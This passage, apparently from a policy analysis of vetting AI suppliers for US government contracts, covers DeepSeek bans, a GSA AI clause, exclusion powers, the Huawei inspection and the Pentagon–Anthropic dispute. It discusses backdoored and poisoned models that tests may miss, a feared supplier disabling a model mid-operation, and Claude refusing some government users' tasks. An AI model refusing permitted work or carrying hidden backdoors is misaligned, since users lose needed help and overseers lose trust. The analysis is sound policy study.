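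The Pentagon has recently moved the other way on cybersecurity, towards more self-reporting. In July 2026 it suspended the next phase of its certification scheme and told contracting officers to remove or revise certification requirements in new and existing contracts. Contractors must still meet NIST's baseline for protecting sensitive information, but in many cases they will assess themselves. The instructions are in the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a revision of its buying rules that Tenaglia signed.

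### Staff

Suppose eight of Larkfield's 60 employees will install and maintain the program on the classified network. Only those eight need clearances, although some of the other 52 train the model and could alter it before delivery.

The defence act also limits who may work on the Pentagon's cloud systems, an issue that drew attention after ProPublica reported on Microsoft's engineers in China. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* advises contractors to verify the citizenship of everyone working on these systems and to expect audits of their subcontractors for foreign owners and staff. A citizenship check would have exposed Microsoft's arrangement, but it would probably have missed the North Korean impostor at KnowBe4, who used a real American's identity.

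### Where the model comes from

In Section 1532 of the defence act, which deals with the origin of AI models, Congress treated two groups of developers differently. AGORA reproduces the text in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

The first group is DeepSeek and its parent, the Chinese investment firm High Flyer. Congress gave the Pentagon 30 days from enactment, until mid-January 2026, to remove their AI from its systems. Contractors may not use it when performing a Pentagon contract. The ban also covers AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it directly or indirectly holds a stake of at least 20%.

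The second, much larger group includes any AI company based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, any on certain US government lists, and any under unmitigated foreign ownership, control or influence by one of those countries. For this group, Congress only required the Secretary of Defense to consider issuing guidance against AI the Secretary finds to be a national security risk. If the Secretary issues the guidance, contractors must stop using that AI on Pentagon work too.

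Some summaries leave out this difference. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1532 as prohibiting AI from the listed countries in general, and the law firm Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* also puts both groups under the heading of banned AI. A contractor who relied on either might reject a model the law still allows. Larkfield's base model is lawful for Pentagon work if its developer has no connection with DeepSeek or High Flyer and the Secretary has issued no guidance against it.

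Larkfield's own position depends on its investor. If DCSA found that China had influence over the company and no mitigation agreement was in place, Larkfield would belong to the second group. An agreement would remove it from that group, because the definition covers only unmitigated influence.

The ban's wording leaves some cases unresolved. It covers "successor" AI from DeepSeek, but Congress did not define the word. If an American company fine-tunes a DeepSeek model so heavily that most of its weights change, it is unclear whether DeepSeek still counts as the developer. Indirect stakes are also hard to classify. If High Flyer owned half of a fund that owned 30% of a developer, multiplying the two would give 15%, which is below the ownership threshold. But the developer might still count as one that High Flyer funds or supports, since the ban sets no minimum for funding or support.

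The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, testing, counterintelligence and other military work, or for critical missions, and must then take steps to reduce the risk. This makes sense because an agency has to run DeepSeek's models to find out whether they contain backdoors. Another section of the act orders the removal of DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems. Neither section covers civilian agencies. A bill described in SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* would bar Chinese AI throughout the federal government, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism.

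The Pentagon has listed Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models that Booz Allen tested, as a Chinese military company, and the Department of Defense may not contract with companies on that list. Alibaba sued, and in July 2026 a federal court temporarily suspended a related rule against doing business with firms that share a listed company's lobbyists. The Pentagon told its staff to keep treating Alibaba as a listed company for all other purposes. The listing stops Pentagon staff from signing a contract with Alibaba, but Larkfield could download a Qwen model without one, so guidance under section 1532 matters more than the list for open-weight models.

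A contractor that gets the origin of its model wrong may face a legal claim as well as lose the sale. Freshfields expects agencies to require certificates of compliance, and a company that knowingly gives a false one can be liable under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. This gives honest companies a reason to check carefully, but it may also tempt others to avoid finding out too much about where their models came from.

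Congress tried to deal with this temptation for some physical goods. Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that under section 833, a contractor that investigates its supply chain, finds a forbidden item and promptly discloses it may get a temporary waiver to deliver the product. The contractor must show that it did not knowingly buy the item, and must find another source. The waivers apply to breaches of seven sourcing laws and expire at the start of 2028. A similar arrangement for AI would encourage suppliers like Larkfield to trace their models and training data further back.

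### The civilian contract clause

The civilian agency would probably buy the program under terms set by the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use. GSA issued a new clause for AI purchases at the end of September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (K. Sophie Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow.

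The clause applies when an agency buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of it. A contractor's internal use of AI is generally exempt. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause overrides conflicting terms in a supplier's standard agreement. Larkfield, for example, could not rely on its standard terms to keep the agency's documents for training.

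The clause's origin requirements cover the ownership, legal jurisdiction and foreign control of models. GSA relaxed them for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Contractors need not pass the requirements down to the suppliers of these models, but the exception does not cover models that are only open-weight. The distinction is reasonable because outsiders can search published training data for signs of tampering, although they could easily miss 250 poisoned documents. Contractors can show compliance with signed statements from subcontractors and records of their own checks, but the Chinese developer has no contract with Larkfield and no reason to sign anything. Larkfield would have to rely on its own records, which might not satisfy the agency.

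The rules apply to subcontractors that handle government data. A firm that hosts the program must comply because it handles the agency's documents, and it may see them only as far as its work requires. GSA also added a definition for records that reveal how the government uses a model, such as a list of the subjects officials ask about.

Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for this approach during the consultation, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". It works well against leaks but poorly against sabotage. If Larkfield paid a small firm to write the fine-tuning examples, the clause would not bind that firm because it would never handle government data. Yet the firm's staff could poison the model more easily than the hosting company could.

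Larkfield would have 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause, and seven days to report a change that makes the model substantially less accurate, more biased or less well safeguarded. The seven-day rule gives the agency a reason to repeat its tests when a new version causes problems. It does not help with a hidden backdoor, since Larkfield can report only changes it has noticed. The government may also run its own tests and suspend use of the model at any time.

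### Two powers to exclude a supplier

Officials sometimes distrust a supplier for a reason that no ordinary check would reveal. Two statutes, both of which the Pentagon used against Anthropic in 2026, let them exclude such a supplier. Both statutes require officials to find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk, and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Officials must also notify Congress.

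| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Defense or the head of the Army, Navy or Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| What it covers | Information technology for national security systems | Information technology and telecommunications more generally |
| Who recommends it | The Pentagon's acquisition chief and chief information officer, using an intelligence assessment | The agency's acquisition chief and chief information officer |
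| Notice to the supplier | None required beforehand | 30 days to respond, though the agency can act first in an urgent case |
| Court review | None if the Secretary restricts disclosure of the reasons | A federal appeals court, if the supplier petitions within 60 days |

The Pentagon can use its own power only to address supply chain risk, which it defines as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system in order to spy through it or degrade it. A supplier's high prices or mediocre work would not qualify. Poor protection of its own model weights would not qualify either, it seems, unless someone could use the weakness to attack the government's system. The power also applies only where the tender or contract already includes a requirement or an evaluation factor about supply chain risk.

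Suppose the Pentagon's intelligence office learns that the Chinese company has been asking the fund about Larkfield's classified work. The Secretary could reject Larkfield's bid, or order a larger contractor not to use Larkfield as a subcontractor. The notice to Congress would have to explain why a gentler measure, such as a stricter agreement with the fund, was not reasonably available.

The Secretary could also withhold the reasons, after finding that disclosure would be the greater risk to national security. There is a good argument for this, since an explanation might reveal who had told the Americans about the conversations. But then nobody outside the government could correct a mistake. If the report had been about a different fund with a similar name, Larkfield might never find out why it lost the contract.

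The House Armed Services Committee has considered an amendment to protect American suppliers that hold a facility clearance. When the Pentagon acts on a supply chain risk that affects one of these suppliers, it would have to notify the company and let it respond. This seems a sensible compromise, because DCSA has already vetted these companies and officials could describe the concern in general terms without revealing its source.

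### Reporting incidents after the award

Pentagon contractors that hold sensitive defence information must already report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. They must also hand over any malicious software they isolate and give investigators access to the affected equipment on request. Officials must not treat a report by itself as proof of poor security, which removes one reason not to report.

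This rule is meant to protect government information, and AI suppliers can fall outside it. It does not apply to contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products. It also may not cover the theft of a model's weights from a research network that holds no defence information, even if the Pentagon uses that model every day.

Two U.S. Senate bills would fill the gap. One, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, was introduced by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand on 2 June and went to the Armed Services Committee. It would require suppliers of advanced models to report within 72 hours any stolen weights, poisoned data, compromised suppliers or foreign attempts to gain access, and within seven days any serious vulnerability, backdoor or worrying behaviour by a model. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress.

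*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a second bill, by Senators Jim Banks and Gillibrand, which was still a proposal in October. It has similar deadlines but covers companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. These companies would also have to tell the Pentagon who can access their model weights, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

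The two deadlines in Gillibrand's bill overlap awkwardly. A company that finds a backdoor would have seven days to report it, but only 72 hours if poisoned data caused it. The duty to report foreign attempts could also produce too many reports. A laboratory that traced ten hostile emails a day to a foreign service would have to send the Pentagon 3,650 reports a year, and the important ones would be hard to spot. How well this duty works would depend heavily on the guidance that the bill requires the Pentagon to publish on what is worth reporting.

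Under the Banks bill, the Pentagon would keep a current record of who can access the model weights at every large AI supplier. That record would be very useful to investigators after a theft, but also to a foreign intelligence service looking for someone to recruit.

The deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident. Discovery took about 15 months in the SolarWinds case, so a 72-hour rule would have saved little time unless it had led someone to investigate the earlier clues. Larkfield would probably fall outside both bills anyway. The Pentagon might not consider its model advanced enough for the first, and the company is too small for the second.

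### Britain and Australia

Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, lets public bodies exclude a supplier that threatens national security. Ministers can also add the supplier to a published debarment list. The supplier can normally respond before this happens and can challenge the decision in court. Larkfield would therefore have a better chance of correcting a mistake in Britain than under the Pentagon's power, but a public listing could damage its other business more.

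Australia ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems in February 2025, ten months before the US Congress acted on DeepSeek by passing section 1532. A 2024 direction also requires Australian agencies to look for foreign ownership, control or influence in the technology they buy. The direction covers ordinary office systems, so Larkfield's investor would be an issue in Australia even without a classified contract.

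### After every check

Suppose Larkfield passes every check. The fund gives up its seat on the board and DCSA accepts a mitigation agreement. Eight employees get their clearances. The base model has no connection with DeepSeek or High Flyer, the Secretary has issued no guidance against it, and the civilian agency is satisfied with Larkfield's records.

Nobody has found out whether the Chinese developer's weights contained a backdoor when Larkfield downloaded them. If they did, fine-tuning may not have removed it, and the TrojAI detectors could have missed it. The two agencies also do not know whether the firm that wrote the training examples is honest, whether a foreign service has recruited one of the 52 uncleared employees, or whether the fund has another backer it has not disclosed.

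If Larkfield replaced the Chinese model with an American one, a backdoor planted by a Chinese developer would be much less likely, but the same firm would still write the examples and the same employees would still train the new model.

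## How supplier vetting has worked in practice

### Britain's inspection of Huawei

Nobody had checked for a backdoor in the weights that Larkfield downloaded. Britain examined the products of the Chinese telecoms supplier Huawei for more than ten years, and an official board published regular reports on the work. These reports are probably the best public evidence of what close inspection can achieve.

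BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, chose Huawei in 2005 as a supplier for its new national network. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the government. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but the staff were British citizens with high-level security clearances. Huawei gave them the source code and hardware of products used in Britain. They looked for weaknesses and reported what they found to Huawei, the network operators and the government.

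A parliamentary committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government then set up an oversight board under a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Each year the board had outside auditors check whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the company's UK security evaluation centre, and they found no serious problem.

The problems were in Huawei's products. For its first few years the board advised that the centre had sufficiently reduced the risk to national security, but in 2018 it lowered this to "limited assurance". One reason was the gap that Thompson had exploited between source code, which the inspectors read, and compiled programs, which the networks ran. To confirm that the two matched, the inspectors had to compile the source code themselves and get an identical program. Huawei's build process was so untidy that they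 often could not, so finding no problems in the source code was weak evidence that the installed equipment was secure.

The code was also poor. The board's 2019 report describes a base-station product that contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. To fix a flaw in OpenSSL, an engineer would have had to find and repair every affected copy. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. This is only mildly reassuring, because careless code gives every attacker more flaws to exploit and makes a deliberate one hard to spot among hundreds of accidental ones.

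Inspection reduced the risk somewhat. The centre reported several hundred weaknesses in a single year, and in 2019 it found one of national significance. The operators dealt with it before any known exploitation. But new products kept arriving with the same kinds of flaws. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion on better engineering, but in 2021 the board could still give only limited assurance. The board never reported finding a backdoor planted by the Chinese state.

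### From limits to removal

In January 2020 the British government accepted some of this risk. It barred Huawei from the most sensitive parts of the new 5G networks and capped its share of the rest at 35%. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other chips, and that the centre could no longer expect to judge their security. In July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

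Britain therefore gave up on mitigation because it expected inspection to get worse, not because inspectors had caught Huawei spying. American officials and many Conservative MPs had also been pressing for a ban, so it is hard to know how much the technical advice mattered. Ministers estimated that that year's decisions would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

The ban also left the operators depending mainly on two large suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia. Depending on a trusted supplier has its own risks. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for about 30 million users of the O2 network for most of a day.

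An inspector of AI models would have a harder job than the staff in Banbury, who could read the supplier's source code. A model's weights contain no source code, and a supplier may release a new model before the inspector has finished examining the last one.

### Checking contractors by the thousand

Britain set up a centre for one company, but the Pentagon buys from more than 200,000. It designed the three-level Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether these suppliers protect the government's information.

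| Level | Information the contractor holds | Security requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information that is not public | 15 basic ones | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110, from NIST's standard | The contractor or an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Sensitive information that leading state hackers are likely to want | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

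The level 2 requirements come from a NIST standard that contractors with sensitive information have had to meet since the end of 2017. For most of that time, contractors assessed their own compliance. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, gave itself 104 points in 2021 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. The following year, a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score for almost a year, by which time investigators had demanded its records. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case. The case shows that a self-assessment can be badly wrong, though one company cannot show how common this is.

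The Pentagon began putting CMMC requirements into contracts in November 2025, mostly with self-assessment. The second phase, due a year later, would have sent outside assessors to many level 2 companies. The Pentagon suspended that phase in July 2026 while a task force reviewed the whole programme.

Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses on CMMC reform, totalling over 10,000 pages. More than half supported the pause. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said the programme was hitting small and medium-sized businesses "inappropriately hard". The Pentagon had estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small company about $100,000 every three years. For a company that earns $1 million a year from defence work, that is over 3% of its defence revenue, excluding any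 spending on security itself.

The responses are good evidence of the burden but poor evidence about security, because many came from companies that would have had to pay. The assessors also had money at stake, but they reasonably asked how anyone would now prove that contractors were following the rules. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that the halt probably happened partly because companies were struggling to meet the existing standard. If so, the Pentagon has postponed outside checks partly because many contractors might have failed them.

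Davies objects that CMMC checks a company at one moment, while attackers keep changing their methods. She also points out that it doesn't cover protecting factory machinery. Harper reports that the Pentagon will meanwhile rely on self-assessments and a limited number of government inspections. The Pentagon could encourage more honest self-assessments at modest cost by choosing some of those inspections at random. If inspectors visited 5% of contractors a year, they would have about a 14% chance of discovering a false score within three years, and the False Claims Act would make discovery expensive for the contractor.

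### Too few people to do the vetting

Other audits have found that vetting often fails because there are too few staff to do it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2018 that DCSA's predecessor had not carried out security reviews at about 60% of cleared contractor sites in fiscal 2016. In December 2020, the month FireEye discovered the SolarWinds intrusion, the GAO reported that none of 23 civilian agencies had fully adopted all seven basic practices for managing supply chain risk, and that 14 had adopted none.

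The Pentagon's inspector general found something similar in research funding. Two people were overseeing the vetting of 27,000 awards for ties to China and other adversaries (Sternstein, 2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties*). If they had split the awards and reviewed them all themselves in a single year, they would have had about nine minutes for each.

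The Pentagon now plans to have AI screen the researchers, which could greatly reduce the reviewers' workload. If software picked out 2% of the awards for a closer look, the same two people would have 540 to review, or about one each per working day. But nobody would look at the other 98%, so the reviewers would not catch any risks the software missed.

The software also has to distinguish ordinary collaboration from ties that could put funding at risk, which is difficult. Under the Pentagon's rules, writing a paper with a scientist in China is not enough to lose funding, and officials must consider a researcher's outside money and affiliations. They learn about these largely from the researcher's own disclosures. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with Pentagon funding, was convicted in 2021 of tax offences and of lying to federal investigators about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme,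 though the court did not find that he had spied. Software that checked only his forms would have missed his part in the programme, but software that compared them with Chinese universities' announcements might have found it.

David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, told Sternstein that automated tools are very useful for finding patterns but human analysts must judge context and intent. Some academics fear an automated repeat of the China Initiative. An official with hundreds of flags to clear may be tempted to agree with the software, so the Pentagon should also have people review a random sample of the awards the software passes. That would show how many risky cases the software misses and whether it flags researchers with Chinese names more often than the facts justify.

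Vetting is weakest after the contract is signed. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Agencies Urge ‘Trust and Verify’ as Supply Chain Cyber Risks Shift*, Adarryl Roberts, chief information officer of the Defense Logistics Agency, says the government has to improve its checks at this stage because hostile investors use mergers to get at defence information. Small businesses make up 60% to 65% of the agency's suppliers, and it has limited insight into their security. If Larkfield passed its ownership test in January and the Luxembourg fund bought another 20% of it in June, the Pentagon would depend largely on Larkfield to report the change.

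### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had passed the Pentagon's vetting. DCSA gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month examination, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk at Anthropic before 2 March 2026. On 3 March, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

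The dispute was about contract terms. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without human control, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law.

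On 24 February Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and said that otherwise he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The formal designation was narrower, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that it led to an order to remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

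Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that the restrictions amounted to a veto over military operations, and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during one. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a current operation, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

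Anthropic replied that it could not do what Michael feared. It gave evidence that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation.

The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version of Claude before delivery. The TrojAI results partly support this argument, because the Pentagon's tests could miss a well-made backdoor. But the tests could miss one from any supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

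### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth used both of the government's exclusion powers, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on one of the challenges in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
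| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who might interfere | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin held that the statute is aimed at covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on its terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied it a fair hearing. Her order does not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic.

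Lin also found serious faults in the procedure. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from its intelligence office, but the assessment came from Michael, who was still negotiating the contract. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials also stated that no gentler measure was available, but they did not record which ones they had considered. These safeguards are meant to ensure that someone who understands foreign espionage has looked at the evidence, and the record does not show that anyone with that knowledge did.

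The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, saw the same events differently. They pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude itself, which had more than once stopped government users from completing a task. The question about the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. They held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond, and that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

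For other suppliers, the part of the D.C. Circuit's Anthropic decision that will matter most is the majority's reading of the statute. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully, with or without a bad motive. The majority considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding from the wording and history of the law that Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She argued that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a supply chain risk.

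The two courts also gave different weight to the refused tasks. Lin examined one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Those refusals are a real failure for a user who needs an answer, but they are weak evidence that the version built for national security work would fail in the same way.

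### Whether a supplier's restrictions are a supply chain risk

There is a good argument that a supplier's restrictions on its software can be a supply-chain risk. A commander whose software refuses a lawful order during a battle loses the same capability whether a spy or the supplier caused the refusal. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, defends the ruling, arguing that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. At the hearing in May, Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Even a well-intentioned supplier may be unable to predict exactly when its model will refuse.

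The opposing view is that Congress created this power to counter hostile interference. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe the threats it had in mind. CCIA, which represents technology companies and so has an interest in the outcome, warns that the government could use the power to coerce suppliers.

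The second view is more convincing on counterintelligence grounds. An agency can read a supplier's restrictions before it signs and, if it dislikes them, buy a different model and require its main contractors to do the same. A spy's interference is hidden, which is the best reason for letting officials act quickly and sometimes without warning. The Pentagon would also lose little under the narrower reading. If a foreign service had corrupted an honest supplier's product, that service would be the saboteur, and the Pentagon could exclude the product without proving anything about the supplier's motives.

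Under the broader reading, contractors who see the label can no longer tell whether officials have evidence of spying or merely dislike a licence. That reading also gives suppliers a reason to keep quiet about their models' weaknesses. Anthropic said openly that Claude was not ready for autonomous weapons, which an authorising official needs to know, and it was excluded partly because it insisted on a contract term to that effect.

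The exclusion under the second statute stands for now. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in April, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, as quoted by MeriTalk, against judicial interference in military purchasing during a conflict. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December whether to rehear the case.

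The designation has affected more of Anthropic's business than the law requires. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advised in March that the contract clauses cover only defence work and leave contractors free to use Claude elsewhere. But over 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, published in Law360, suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether. For a cautious contractor, that may be cheaper than proving which of its projects used Claude.

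### Chinese models already in use

The Pentagon could order Claude's removal within 180 days because it bought the model through a few known suppliers. Open-weight models are harder to exclude, since anyone can download one without telling the developer or the government.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on how widely American companies use Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Companies choose these models because they cost little, perform well and are easy to adapt. The chairs call their use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

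Larkfield could delete the Chinese model's weights in a minute, but it would then have to fine-tune and test a replacement, and each government customer might have to assess the new version. Larkfield may also have used the Chinese model to write training examples for the replacement, or to write code that is still in its product. If it kept no record of this, it could not say with confidence that the Chinese model's influence had gone.

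Removing a supplier's equipment can cost far more than budgeted, as happened in telecoms. In 2020 Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help small American carriers replace equipment from two Chinese companies, Huawei and ZTE. The approved costs came to almost $5 billion, and Congress did not cover the difference until December 2024. The comparison probably overstates the cost for AI, because replacing software requires no construction work. However, the carriers knew where their equipment was, whereas agencies may not know everywhere they use a supplier's AI.

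The chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Tests so far have not shown that Beijing has sabotaged a Chinese model, so nobody can say how much security a ban would gain. The argument for acting early is that switching models later becomes more expensive with every product built on the Chinese ones. This argument is strongest for sensitive systems, where the possible harm is greatest and there are fewer products to replace. Banning a company from using a Chinese model to sort restaurant reviews would cost money and protect very little.

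### Fewer suppliers

When an agency excludes a supplier, the remaining suppliers take on its work. Suppose an agency divides its work equally among four AI suppliers, and a foreign service has a 5% chance of compromising one of them in a year and a 1% chance of compromising each of the others. On average, 2% of the agency's work would be exposed each year. If the agency drops the riskiest supplier and divides the work among the other three, the figure falls to 1%.

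If all four suppliers carry the same 1% risk, dropping one leaves the average at 1%. The agency gains no security, and a single compromise now affects a third of its work instead of a quarter. The remaining suppliers also face less competition, so they can charge more and have less reason to accept demanding security terms.

Britain had grounds for placing Huawei in the first case, because its own inspectors had spent years documenting the state of Huawei's code. The Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable models, which puts Anthropic closer to the second case, at least for espionage and sabotage. The government does not yet know which case applies to the Chinese models, but it could find out more by repeatedly testing the most widely used ones and publishing the results.
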